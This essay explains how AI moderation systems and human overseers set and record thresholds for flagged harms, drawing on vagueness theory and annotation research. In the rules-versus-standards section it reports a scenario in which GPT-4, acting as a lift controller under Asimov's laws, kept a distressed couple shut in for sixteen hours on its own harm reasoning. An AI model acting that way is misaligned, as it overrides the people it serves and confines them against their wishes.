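# How AI systems and their human overseers agree on where a flagged harm begins

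## What a flagged harm is and why its edge is vague

A flag is a report, by a person or an AI system, that a case falls under a named category of harm, such as harassment or a credible threat of violence. Companies that run chatbots and social networks use AI systems to raise flags because their users write far more than any staff could read. An overseer is a person or body with authority to review an AI system's flags and rule on what a category covers. The overseer and the AI system each use a category threshold, the lowest point on a scale of severity or evidence at which a case counts as belonging to the category. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, said in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that any system of this kind will have some threshold that separates users who are role-playing or fantasising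 from users who might be serious. The AI system and the overseer may put that threshold in different places, and the ordinary meanings of "credible" and "threat" don't determine where it belongs.

### The review chain

Late in a long conversation about a former employer, a user might type this to a chatbot: "I know what time he locks up. Somebody should make him pay." The first check is automatic. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools the company uses at this stage, including classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with the digital fingerprints of known material). If one of these tools flags the message, a trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour, because an automated system can pick up a signal but miss the intent. The reviewer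 may dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation.

Suppose the reviewer finds no sign that the message is a joke or part of a novel, and still can't decide. The user has named no act, and "somebody" may not mean the user. More reading won't help, because the doubt is now about what the category covers. So the case goes to the policy owner, who has the final say on the definition. The policy owner rules that a veiled statement counts when the writer shows knowledge of the victim's routine. The people in the chain now have one more settled case, but the ruling doesn't affect the classifier until someone retrains it or changes its instructions.

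A disagreement between an AI system and its overseer about where a flagged harm begins can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, the AI might flag messages that score at least 70 on a severity scale from 0 to 100, while the overseer would want flags from 50. If no message reaches 50 in the first week and twelve score between 50 and 70 in the second, the overseer sees zero flags both weeks. The overseer can tell the two weeks apart only by looking at conversations the AI didn't flag.

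The opposite mismatch is much easier to notice. If the AI system flags from 30, reviewers see the extra cases and dismiss them. An organisation that adjusts its system only in response to what reviewers see will therefore learn a lot about over-flagging and almost nothing about under-flagging, and will tend to raise the AI's threshold.

### The sorites argument

It is hard to write a definition that tells both sides exactly where the line runs, and the sorites paradox shows why. The paradox is usually credited to the Megarian philosopher Eubulides, in the fourth century BC, and takes its name from *soros*, the Greek for heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If some number of grains does not make a heap, one more grain won't change that. So a million grains do not make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for an argument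 of this type. The cases must form a series along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbours must differ only slightly, and the word must clearly apply at one end and clearly not apply at the other.

Threats meet the conditions. Picture an invented series of 101 messages. Message 1 reads "He ate my leftovers, I'm going to kill him", with a laughing face. Message 101 names a man, his address, Friday at six and the knife that the writer has bought to use on him. Each message differs from the one before by a single small change: the laughing face goes, a street name replaces "his place", "one of these days" becomes "this month". Then:

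1. Message 1 is not a credible threat.
2. For every n, if message n is not a credible threat, neither is message n + 1.
3. Therefore message 101 is not a credible threat.

The conclusion is absurd, but the logic is valid and the first premise is plainly true, so the second premise must be false. But if it is false, then somewhere in the series a message that is not a credible threat is followed by one that is, and the two differ only by a street name. Reviewers would struggle to defend that distinction on appeal. The argument also works in reverse, starting with the knife and ending with the leftovers, in which case it concludes that the joke is a threat.

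In the version that philosophers call the forced march, a speaker has to classify the cases one at a time, in order. A reviewer working through a queue does nearly the same. Every message resembles the one she has just cleared, so to be consistent she has to clear it too, until she either clears message 101 or switches at a point that she can't justify. The philosopher Diana Raffman has suggested that the switch also changes how the speaker would judge earlier cases, so that once she calls message 60 a threat, she would also call messages 55 to 59 threats, though she has just cleared them. Critics reply that this is a point about psychology and doesn't affect the abstract argument. But the psychology matters for oversight, because if Raffman is right, two reviewers with identical standards could disagree about message 55 just because their queues ran in different directions.

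### Three accounts of the edge

Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in the argument. In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) counts supervaluationism, the degree theory of truth and the epistemic theory among the most popular answers. A reviewer who took these theories seriously would have a different task under each.

On the epistemic theory, vagueness is a form of ignorance, so the series does have a first threatening message, but we cannot know which one it is. Timothy Williamson, who defends this theory, holds that speakers fix a word's boundary by the way they use it, but that the pattern of use is too complicated for anyone to work the boundary out. He adds a margin-for-error principle, by which a reviewer knows that a message is a threat only if a barely milder message would also be a threat, since otherwise she is right by luck. On this view, when two reviewers disagree about message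 55, one of them is mistaken, but by the same principle neither can learn which, however good their training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the theory multiplies mysteries, with unknowable boundaries that depend in an unknowable way on unknowable patterns of use.

Supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden line. They hold that a vague word has a range of admissible sharpenings, which are precise definitions that all respect its clear cases. One sharpening of "credible threat" might require an identifiable victim, another a victim and a time. Message 101 is a threat on every sharpening, so calling it a threat is true. Message 55 is a threat on only some, so calling it a threat is neither true nor false. "There is a first threatening message" is still true, because every sharpening has one, even though it isn't true of any particular message that it comes first. Critics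 find this hard to accept. A reviewer who does accept it has to stipulate a line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes how people judge such stipulations by their simplicity, fruitfulness and conservation of established usage, since they can't be judged by their truth. It also notes that a speaker can't make an everyday word precise merely by intending it. A policy owner who draws a sharp line is therefore departing from the word's everyday meaning and ought to tell users so.

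Degree theorists hold that a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Suppose "this message is not a threat" is fully true of message 1, fully false of message 101, and 0.01 less true at each step. On a standard rule from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an if-then statement falls short of full truth by however much less true its second half is than its first. Each of the hundred if-then steps in the argument is then true to degree 0.99, so each looks fine, even though together they lead from full truth to full falsehood.

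On this account, the reviewer can report a score. A new OpenAI classifier for images of child sexual abuse already gives human reviewers a score to indicate what an image contains, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). But a score of 0.6 could be a degree of truth, a 60% chance that the facts put the case inside the category, or the share of judges who would put it there. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* shows how easy it is to confuse these. It models "tall" with a threshold that varies at random around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that a man of height h counts as tall is then Φ((h − 180)/5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm. The curve is smooth, although each draw of the threshold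 is a sharp line. A group of judges who each had a sharp line would produce the same curve if their lines varied in the same way.

One problem with degree theory is that someone must justify calling a message a threat to degree 0.6 rather than 0.58. Another is that threats vary along several dimensions, so a message that mentions only a time may be neither more nor less of a threat than one that mentions only a weapon.

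An overseer doesn't have to decide which of the three accounts is right, because on each of them a person ends up stipulating where the harm begins. If the hidden line exists, nobody can find it, and a score still needs a cut-off before anyone can ban a user. The practical questions are who stipulates the line and how openly. Adding a middle label such as "unclear" replaces one vague edge with two, and someone still has to stipulate both, since the borderline region has no sharp beginning or end either. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

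### Missing facts, ambiguity and open texture

Much of what looks like vagueness in a review queue is ordinary ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better method could settle, from absolute ones, which no method could. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, and a reviewer who can't tell whether a threat is credible can check whether the victim exists. Only absolute cases are borderline in the sense that matters for thresholds, which is that a competent judge who knows all the relevant facts could place them on either side of the category's edge. It is easy to mistake a relative case for an absolute one. A snake's tail, for example, seems to have no definite beginning, but anatomists can locate it by following the rib cage to its end.

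Ambiguity is a different defect from vagueness and is easier to fix. An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, and the speaker can say which one she intends. "Threat", for example, can mean a threat that someone makes or a threat that someone poses. A teenager who screams a threat at an opponent in a game probably doesn't pose one, while a user who politely asks when the guards change shift may pose a threat without having made one. A policy owner needs only a sentence to specify which meaning applies, but that meaning will still be vague.

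Open texture is harder to deal with because it concerns cases nobody has thought of yet. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his example of a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Our past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether such a creature is still one. Waismann held that "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot", since rules can only close the gaps that their writer foresees. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, which belong to the word's core of settled meaning. Roller skates and toy cars fall into a surrounding penumbra, where the rule's wording gives no clear result.

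Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often shows up when a background assumption fails. The word "mother" worked well while the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. A rule about threats depends on a similar assumption, that whoever words a threat also sends it. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to "sort things out" with his landlord, and the agent writes and sends a menacing letter. Past usage does not settle who made the threat, or whether anyone did. The policy owner can rule on the case, let the word split into two senses or coin a new term. Some open texture will remain whichever they choose, so a category of harm needs an owner for as long as people use it.

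### Why two judges disagree

Two reviewers might reach different decisions on the message about the employer who locks up. They may disagree about *facts*, because only one of them has read an earlier turn in which the user says he is writing a play. Even if they have read the same conversation, they may disagree about *wording*, because one thinks a "threat" requires a stated act and the other thinks a hint is enough. They may disagree about *values*, because one thinks missing an attacker is far worse than treating an angry man as dangerous, while the other has in mind the cases Leyton-Brown mentioned to CityNews, of parents who got into trouble over a photograph of their child in the bath. Or the disagreement may be *noise*, variation with no reason behind it, as when the same reviewer clears the message on Monday and flags it on Thursday.

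It helps to identify whether a disagreement comes from facts, wording, noise or values before trying to fix it. Checking the record can settle a dispute about facts, a better definition can settle one about wording, and averaging repeated judgments reduces noise. None of these resolves a difference in values, so someone with authority has to decide. If a company responds to a difference in values by lengthening its definition, the same people will probably disagree about the new wording. Values and noise have the most influence in borderline cases, because the facts are known and the definition doesn't settle the answer.

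### Category thresholds and action thresholds

Deciding that a message is a credible threat doesn't settle what to do about it. An action threshold is the point from which a flag leads to a given step, such as human review, a ban or a call to the police. A single category of harm can have several. OpenAI bans users who break its rules on violence, but notifies the police only when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The step can also depend on the category. OpenAI's earlier statement *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company might refer threats against other people to the police, but was not referring cases of self-harm. Action thresholds can also change, so that the same case would lead to a different step. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned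 the account of the person later suspected of the Tumbler Ridge shooting without alerting the police. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, OpenAI's newer criteria would have led to a referral.

An action threshold can reasonably be lower than the category threshold. Reading a conversation is a much smaller step than sending the police, so human review can begin well before anyone is sure that the category applies. Problems arise when people use one threshold in place of the other. A reviewer who dreads sending police to someone's home may not label a message a threat. Her label then reflects her opinion of police visits, and training a classifier on such labels will build that opinion into how it identifies threats.

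### Why later events seldom verify a flag

People who flag harm rarely learn whether they were right, in part because a successful flag prevents the event that would have confirmed it. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and said that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges.

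Even an arrest may not show whether a flag was correct. In one case that OpenAI cited, the Brazilian authorities alleged that a farmer had spent two months talking with ChatGPT about how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The events as Rijo relates them are consistent both with a false alarm and with an attack that the arrest prevented.

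Other harms happen but stay hidden. Someone who is harassed may close her account and tell nobody, and in the company's data she looks like any other user who lost interest. If she does complain, a moderator has to decide whether she was harassed. That decision is a second judgment about the same vague category, so it isn't an independent check on the first.

Whether a message is a credible threat depends on what it was when its author wrote it. This category looks more promising because an attack is at least a public event, but an attack or its absence doesn't settle whether an earlier message was a credible threat. A man can make a credible threat and then lose his nerve, and another can commit an attack after conversations that no reasonable reviewer would have flagged.

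## Choosing whose judgment sets the human threshold

Later events rarely show whether a flag was right, so overseers usually check an AI system's flags against people's judgments. But people disagree about where a harm begins. An organisation therefore has to choose whose judgments to use, and how to combine them, before it has a "human threshold" to compare the AI system with.

### How far people differ

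In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 prompts. This produced 15,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers fixed only the ends of the scale, with a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a question about how to traffic children across borders at 100. Participants placed everything else according to their own values.

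To get borderline prompts, the researchers took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write versions of each at 11 levels of harm, producing 62,612 prompts. For a prompt about illegal gun sales, the versions ranged from a question about the legal steps for buying a firearm to a request for a smuggling guide. An algorithm then picked 150 prompts that covered many types of harm, aiming to take 64% from the middle three levels and only 2% from the two extremes. The algorithm used the levels assigned by the language model and had no data on whether people disagreed. Participants later disagreed more about prompts from the middle and upper-middle levels.

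Ratings depended far more on what a prompt asked for than on who rated it. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, while those involving psychological or social harm got relatively low ones. Participants' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Participants gave higher ratings if they had seen more toxicity online or used social media more often, and lower ratings if they were men, liberal or more educated. Prompts and traits together explained about 30%.

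That leaves most of the variation unexplained. Each person rated each prompt once, so the ratings alone can't separate a lasting personal standard from a passing mood. But some of the unexplained variation must be lasting, because a person's ratings of some prompts helped to predict their ratings of others. When Li and colleagues showed 100 of a participant's ratings to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, its predictions for the other 50 prompts were off by 20 points on average, compared with 25 when they showed it the group's average ratings instead.

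Specialised safety models did much worse. WildGuard is a guard model, a type of model built to classify text by harm. Its yes-or-no labels differed from people's ratings by 40 points on average, compared with 39 for random answers. Its probabilities were a little closer, at 36 points.

The choice of prompts affects all of these figures. Suppose half the participants rate a prompt 20 and the other half rate it 80. Any single score between the two misses by 30 points on average, and a yes or a no, which count as 100 and 0, misses by 50. A test full of such prompts makes any model that gives everyone the same answer look bad, and a yes-or-no model look worst. It also exaggerates the benefit of tailoring predictions to each person. Li and colleagues included six clear-cut prompts as a check, and participants rated the harmful ones 92 on average and the benign ones 7. A correct yes or no on those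 prompts would miss by only 7 or 8 points. So WildGuard's 40 points is not an error rate for ordinary traffic, where clear cases are presumably much more common. The shortage of clear cases probably also lowers the share of variation that the prompts explain, since these prompts differ less in harmfulness than ordinary messages do.

### Moderators who overrule each other

Li and colleagues told participants to use their own values, so disagreement was to be expected. People who work under shared rules disagree too. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of logs from volunteer moderators in 24 communities on the discussion site Reddit, covering about 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. Disputed cases, in which at least two moderators made conflicting decisions, accounted for 13.5% of all decisions.

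They describe this as one in seven cases, but the share of cases must be lower because every disputed case involves at least two decisions. The 578,251 decisions in disputed cases therefore represent at most about 289,000 cases, or 8% of the 3.7 million comments in the logs. The true rate of disagreement could be higher, since the logs don't record when a moderator disagrees with a colleague but lets the matter drop. The communities had volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so neither figure is a good estimate for Reddit as a whole.

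Many of these disputes weren't about where harm begins. In one, a keyword filter removed a comment because it contained the word "europoor", which the writer had used to joke about himself. The study counts such filters as moderators, so a person who restores a removed comment creates a disputed case. It is unclear how common this is. Alipour and colleagues report that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human, but that cases involving any bot made up only 46% of the disputed total. These figures are hard to reconcile, even though the first counts sequences and the second counts decisions.

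Disputes over intent look more like real disagreement about a threshold. Trolling was the stated reason in almost 10% of disputed cases and about 5% of undisputed ones. A moderator can't tell from a comment whether its writer means it.

When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the moderator who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but it may only show that senior moderators feel freer to overrule people. The researchers treat the last decision in each case as correct, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

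### Five ways to set the line

In a hypothetical team, five reviewers judge credible threats of violence on a severity scale from 0 to 100. Their thresholds for flagging a message are 30, 40, 50, 70 and 80. The two reviewers with the lowest thresholds have received threats themselves.

The policy owner could rule that the line is at 60, even though none of the five would put it there. There would then be one rule and one person to answer for it, and users could object to the rule if the owner published it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) make this case for written guidelines in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, but warn that whoever writes them may disregard minority views unless marginalised people take part. The ruling would also leave out the judgment of anyone else the owner didn't consult.

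In expert adjudication, reviewers discuss the cases they disagree on, or a senior colleague decides them. Experts bring experience and context, and their reasons can help the next reviewer. But experts also disagree with each other. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages they assessed. Adjudication also leaves out people who know a harm because they have suffered it, unless the organisation counts them as experts. An expert who sees only disputed cases will also never see a threat that every reviewer missed.

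Majority vote takes little effort and cancels out a good deal of random error. In the example, a message needs three votes, so the team flags messages at 50 or above, which is the middle reviewer's threshold. That would stay the same even if the reviewer at 30 moved to 49. The two reviewers who have received threats count as two votes for a lower threshold, however much lower they think it should be.

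If the reviewers come mostly from one group, its members will usually decide the result. Gordon and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the combined toxicity ratings of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people. On average, 74% of the raters were White. On a scale from 0 to 4, the classifier's predictions differed from White raters' scores by an average of 0.87 and from Black raters' scores by an average of 1.12.

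Their alternative is to choose a jury. The system first learns to predict how each rater in the dataset would score a new comment. A user then fills twelve seats by describing the jurors, for example by asking for six women and six men, or for a certain number of Black jurors. The system draws matching people from the dataset, predicts their scores and takes the average. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same makeup and returns the median result. In the example, a jury of five that gave three seats to people like the two who have received threats would start flagging at 40 or lower.

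Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Reddit and the chat platform Discord to design juries, and analysed sixteen of them. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as expected from the makeup of the dataset's raters, and they changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The changes fell mostly on divisive comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46% of the time about the comments whose label changed, and 37% of the time about the rest. But the jury system also predicts average ratings better than the standard classifier does, so some of the 13.6% may come from better prediction rather than from the choice of jurors. Running the same system with a jury that matched the original raters would separate the two effects.

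A jury can't include a group that the dataset doesn't record or that has too few members. Its members also never deliberate, since the system only predicts their scores. Demographic labels predict poorly where someone draws the line. The average error of Gordon and colleagues' system fell from 0.90 to 0.81 when they gave it only the raters' group memberships, and to 0.61 when they let it learn about each individual as well. Li and colleagues also found that traits explain little of the variation in harm ratings. An organisation that wants the views of people who have received threats should recruit such people rather than rely on a mix of ages and ethnicities to include them.

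Gordon and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could pick a racist jury, a company could blame the jury for its own decisions, and a leak could expose private facts about jurors, such as their sexual orientation.

The last option is to keep all the ratings. A message at 45 would then carry the label "two out of five" instead of a yes or no. This preserves minority views, and the organisation can decide later how to use them. It also preserves mistakes, which is why Kraus and Kroll (2025) object to treating every rating as equally valid in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds and short tasks to reduce error before anyone interprets the disagreement. Even a careful rating can be incomplete, because a reviewer who has to give one answer may think another is just as reasonable. This is called rating indeterminacy.

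Keeping every rating also requires many raters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing the range of views on a single item takes dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, and the views of anyone the organisation didn't recruit are still missing. Someone also has to decide whether an item should be flagged when two out of five raters call it harmful.

An organisation can keep the individual ratings and still use one of the other methods. It can calculate a majority vote or a differently weighted jury from the same ratings years later, but it can't recover the ratings from a majority label. It is probably best to store who gave which rating, protect the raters' privacy, and have the policy owner state openly how the ratings become a threshold.

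### How the question moves the line

The same people can produce different thresholds depending on what the organisation asks them to do. Röttger and colleagues distinguish *descriptive* annotation, in which people give their own views and disagreement is welcome, from *prescriptive* annotation, in which people apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. Under the prescriptive approach, disagreement means that someone has misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap.

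To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

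| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group's result matters most in practice. People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their personal views. So if a company gives reviewers a one-sentence definition of "credible threat" to apply, their labels will probably reflect where they personally draw the line, though the company will think the labels reflect its policy.

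But high agreement doesn't show that the line is in a sensible place. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. Their rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll conclude that for subjective categories, it is better to rely on people's ordinary understanding than to try to define everything. That would be hard for a company that has to treat users alike, and Röttger and colleagues' figures show how much consistency it would lose. A company can collect both prescriptive and descriptive labels, using separate groups, to check whether reviewers can apply the policy and whether the policy has drifted from what people mean by a threat, respectively.

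Another choice is whether to ask reviewers for facts or for a verdict. One could ask them only whether a message names a victim, a time or a weapon, and have a program count any two of these as a credible threat. Or one could show them that rule and ask whether the message breaks it. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Hadfield and colleagues (2023) found that people label things differently depending on whether the question is factual or normative, meaning a question about whether something breaks a rule.

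The difference carries over into AI systems. Balagopalan and colleagues found that models trained on factual labels reached significantly different judgments from models trained on normative ones. The effect could be larger than that of factors that usually concern researchers, such as dataset size. In *Study*, a news report from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, senior author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that people would label features differently if they knew that a judgment would depend on them. One possible reason is that reviewers look for excuses when deciding whether a user broke a rule, but not when deciding whether a message mentions a knife. An AI system trained on factual labels could therefore disagree with an overseer who judges whether a rule was broken, even if both had the same definition.

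Kraus and Kroll's own case study has a similar gap. They were choosing between two guard models for a company chatbot, one of which flagged 87 of 7,795 questions and the other 1,052. They took 50 questions that only the stricter model had flagged and asked 80 people, chosen to resemble the chatbot's users, whether each one called for a subjective or value-based answer. Most answers leaned towards yes, so they recommended the stricter model. But they didn't ask the participants whether the chatbot should refuse these questions, and someone can think that a question about the death penalty calls for a value judgment and still want an answer to it.

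### What to record before measuring

An organisation should settle these choices before it sees how the AI system performs. Otherwise it can try several panels and wordings, and keep whichever makes the AI look best. For "credible threat of violence", the record should cover:

- whose judgments count, how the organisation recruited these people, and which affected groups are missing
- the exact question, including whether it asks for a personal view, a fact or a verdict under the policy
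- the definition and guidelines that reviewers had in front of them, with the version
- how much of the conversation reviewers saw, and whether they knew what would happen to the user
- the scale and any examples that fixed its ends
- how the organisation picked the cases, and in particular whether it favoured borderline ones
- how many people judged each case, and how their ratings become one threshold, including what happens in a tie
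- who can change any of this, and on what grounds

Reviewers should also record which part of the guidelines each label rests on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) describes how annotators normally don't record this, so the link between guideline and label is lost. With this record, a policy owner who changes one clause can find the labels that depended on it and have reviewers judge only those cases again.

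## Writing the definition and recording decided cases

An organisation that has chosen whose judgment counts must then put that judgment into words that strangers and AI systems can apply. Many stop after a sentence or two. OpenAI's moderation tool for software developers defines harassment as "Content that expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", which helps only a reader who already knows what harassing language is. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, collect several such definitions and argue that a model fills in the rest from its training data and a reviewer from what her institution has always done. A specification gap is a kind of case that the written definition doesn't settle. Two readers can fill the same gap in opposite ways even when both have read the definition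 correctly.

### The parts of a definition

To close the gaps, a definition needs five parts. Required elements are the conditions a case must meet, and exclusions are cases that resemble the harm but fall outside it. A decision order ensures that readers ask the same questions in the same sequence. Boundary notes explain how to decide the kinds of case that have already caused arguments, and worked examples show the reasoning on actual text.

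A short, invented definition of "credible threat of violence" might run like this:

- Scope: read the whole conversation, and ask whether the writer is making a threat. A person who poses a danger without threatening anyone belongs in another category.
- Required elements: (a) a real person or group that the writer could find; (b) a statement or hint that somebody will physically hurt them; (c) a concrete sign, such as a time, a place, a weapon, a step already taken or knowledge of the target's routine.
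- Exclusions: fiction with no real target; threats that the writer quotes in order to report or discuss them; hostility towards the AI system itself.
- Order: check (a), (b) and (c), and stop if one is missing. Then check the exclusions. If you can't decide an element, send the case to the policy owner.
- Boundary notes: a veiled statement meets (b) if the writer knows the target's routine. A condition ("if he comes back") doesn't cancel a threat. A wish that harm will happen by itself doesn't meet (b).
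- Inside: "I know what time he locks up. Somebody should make him pay", about a former employer. The target is real, the statement is veiled but the writer knows the man's routine, and that routine is also the concrete sign.
- Outside: "He ate my leftovers, I'm going to kill him", about a flatmate. The target is real and the words mention killing, but there is no concrete sign.

Writing out the employer example exposes a flaw. The closing time alone satisfies both (b) and (c), so a veiled threat needs no more evidence than an open one. The policy owner may be happy with that, but should choose it deliberately.

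Whether a reader starts with the definition or the exclusions matters most when a case meets the definition and also resembles an exclusion. Suppose a user says he is writing a thriller, but the victim is his real neighbour, at the neighbour's real address. A hurried reader who starts with the exclusions will see that fiction is excluded and stop there. AI models can split in a similar way. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the same moderation policy, from the social network Bluesky, and asked them to cite the passages behind their decisions. When Google's Gemma 4 called a post rude and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it.

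A definition will also exclude some things that people find alarming. Berlin and Swanda describe a request to write a convincing bomb threat in the voice of the person who planted the bomb. Their four reviewers split evenly on whether it was harassment. The written definition excluded it because the request had no identifiable target, and the draft above would do the same. An organisation that wants to catch such requests has to widen (a) or create another category.

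### Rules and standards

The draft is closer to a rule than to a standard. A rule, such as "flag any message that names a weapon and a time", settles in advance what to flag, while a standard, such as "flag any message that a reasonable person would take seriously", leaves much of that to whoever applies it. In a 1992 analysis, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules generally take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same kind of case comes up often.

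Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy owner needs 40 hours to write and test a rule about veiled threats, and that a reviewer can decide a case in two minutes under the rule but needs ten under a standard. The rule saves eight minutes per case, so it makes up for the 40 hours after 300 cases. A large company might see 300 veiled threats in a day but only three menacing letters a year from AI agents acting for their users, so a standard makes more sense for those letters until they become more common.

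Rules and standards also go wrong in different ways. The weapon-and-time rule misses the man who knows when his old boss locks up, and it catches the caterer who writes "I'll murder him on Friday, bring the good knives" before a cooking contest. A reasonable person would judge both correctly, but reasonable people disagree about less clear cases, and a broad standard gives an AI system a lot of room for interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which GPT-4 played a lift controller during a deadly epidemic and was given Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 shut the doors on a couple who wanted to go to the lobby. Sixteen hours into the scenario, with one passenger crying, it was still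 keeping them in, on the grounds that this did less harm than letting them out.

He and colleagues think vagueness can be useful. A vague text can be applied to circumstances its writers didn't foresee, and people who disagree can more easily adopt it, since each can expect their own reading to prevail. Legal systems can tolerate vagueness because they have appeal courts and agencies to correct bad readings. When an AI system applies a vague policy with nobody checking, there is no one to correct it. This is a reason to define a category of harm with rules wherever cases are common, and to use a standard only where a person will review the result.

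### Detailed documents for single categories

Berlin and Swanda take the rule-like approach nearly to its limit. They write a separate document, called a constitution, for each category, and a language model reads all of it every time it labels a conversation. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long. It has the parts listed above, plus a list of behaviours such as stalking and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and a setting for how readily to flag when in doubt. That setting is "HIGH" conservatism, meaning the model should flag a conversation only if every required element is unambiguously present.

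Each constitution calls for two labels. *Intent* records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and *content* records whether harmful material appeared in the conversation. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a defamatory message about a colleague shows intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread may get harassing content back. An organisation may want to treat these cases differently, and it couldn't tell them apart with a single label. A security team looks for people who keep trying, while a consumer product team mainly needs to keep the material off the screen. For threats, Berlin and Swanda ruled that a user who pastes in a threat and asks the model to improve it shows intent, and that a threat quoted in a news report doesn't count as harmful content.

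Berlin and Swanda look for specification gaps by having models from different companies label the same real conversations. They suspect a problem in the document when two capable models read it and disagree, so they don't settle the disagreement by vote. An AI tool traces the disagreement to a section and drafts a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects. The models then label the conversations again to check that the change worked and broke nothing else.

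Berlin and Swanda tested the result on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Six models labelled 1,200 conversations per category, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with the constitution. The largest drop in disagreement, and the headline finding, was 57-fold. It comes from one pair of models judging intent in the harassment category. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph and 0.4 with the constitution. Across the thirty such comparisons that Berlin and Swanda report, the smallest drop was about 1.5-fold and the median about 5.4-fold.

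Some of the improvement probably came from flagging less. The constitution excludes fiction without a real target, insults aimed at the AI and other material that the paragraph left open, and models using it flagged as few as 16 cases of harassment in the sample. Two models will seldom disagree if they flag almost nothing, and a definition that no message could meet would eliminate disagreement.

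Berlin and Swanda also compared models with people. Three reviewers and three models from different companies read the same constitutions and labelled the intent behind 392 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The figures show how often each trio failed to be unanimous, per 1,000 conversations:

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
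| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

A single rule may explain most of the large gap between people and models on non-violent crime. The people split on 118 of the 392 requests, a rate of 301.0 per 1,000. Berlin and Swanda mention about a hundred near-identical requests such as "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" The constitution covers piracy, yet three of the four reviewers in their pool didn't flag these requests, apparently because they didn't see piracy as real crime. If all of these requests are among the 118, only about 18 other splits remain, compared with 33 for the models, some of which may also be about piracy. A one-line reminder that piracy counts might have closed much of the gap. Berlin and Swanda reply to this kind of objection that definitions change too often for a company to keep retraining its reviewers, whereas a model reads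 the current version each time.

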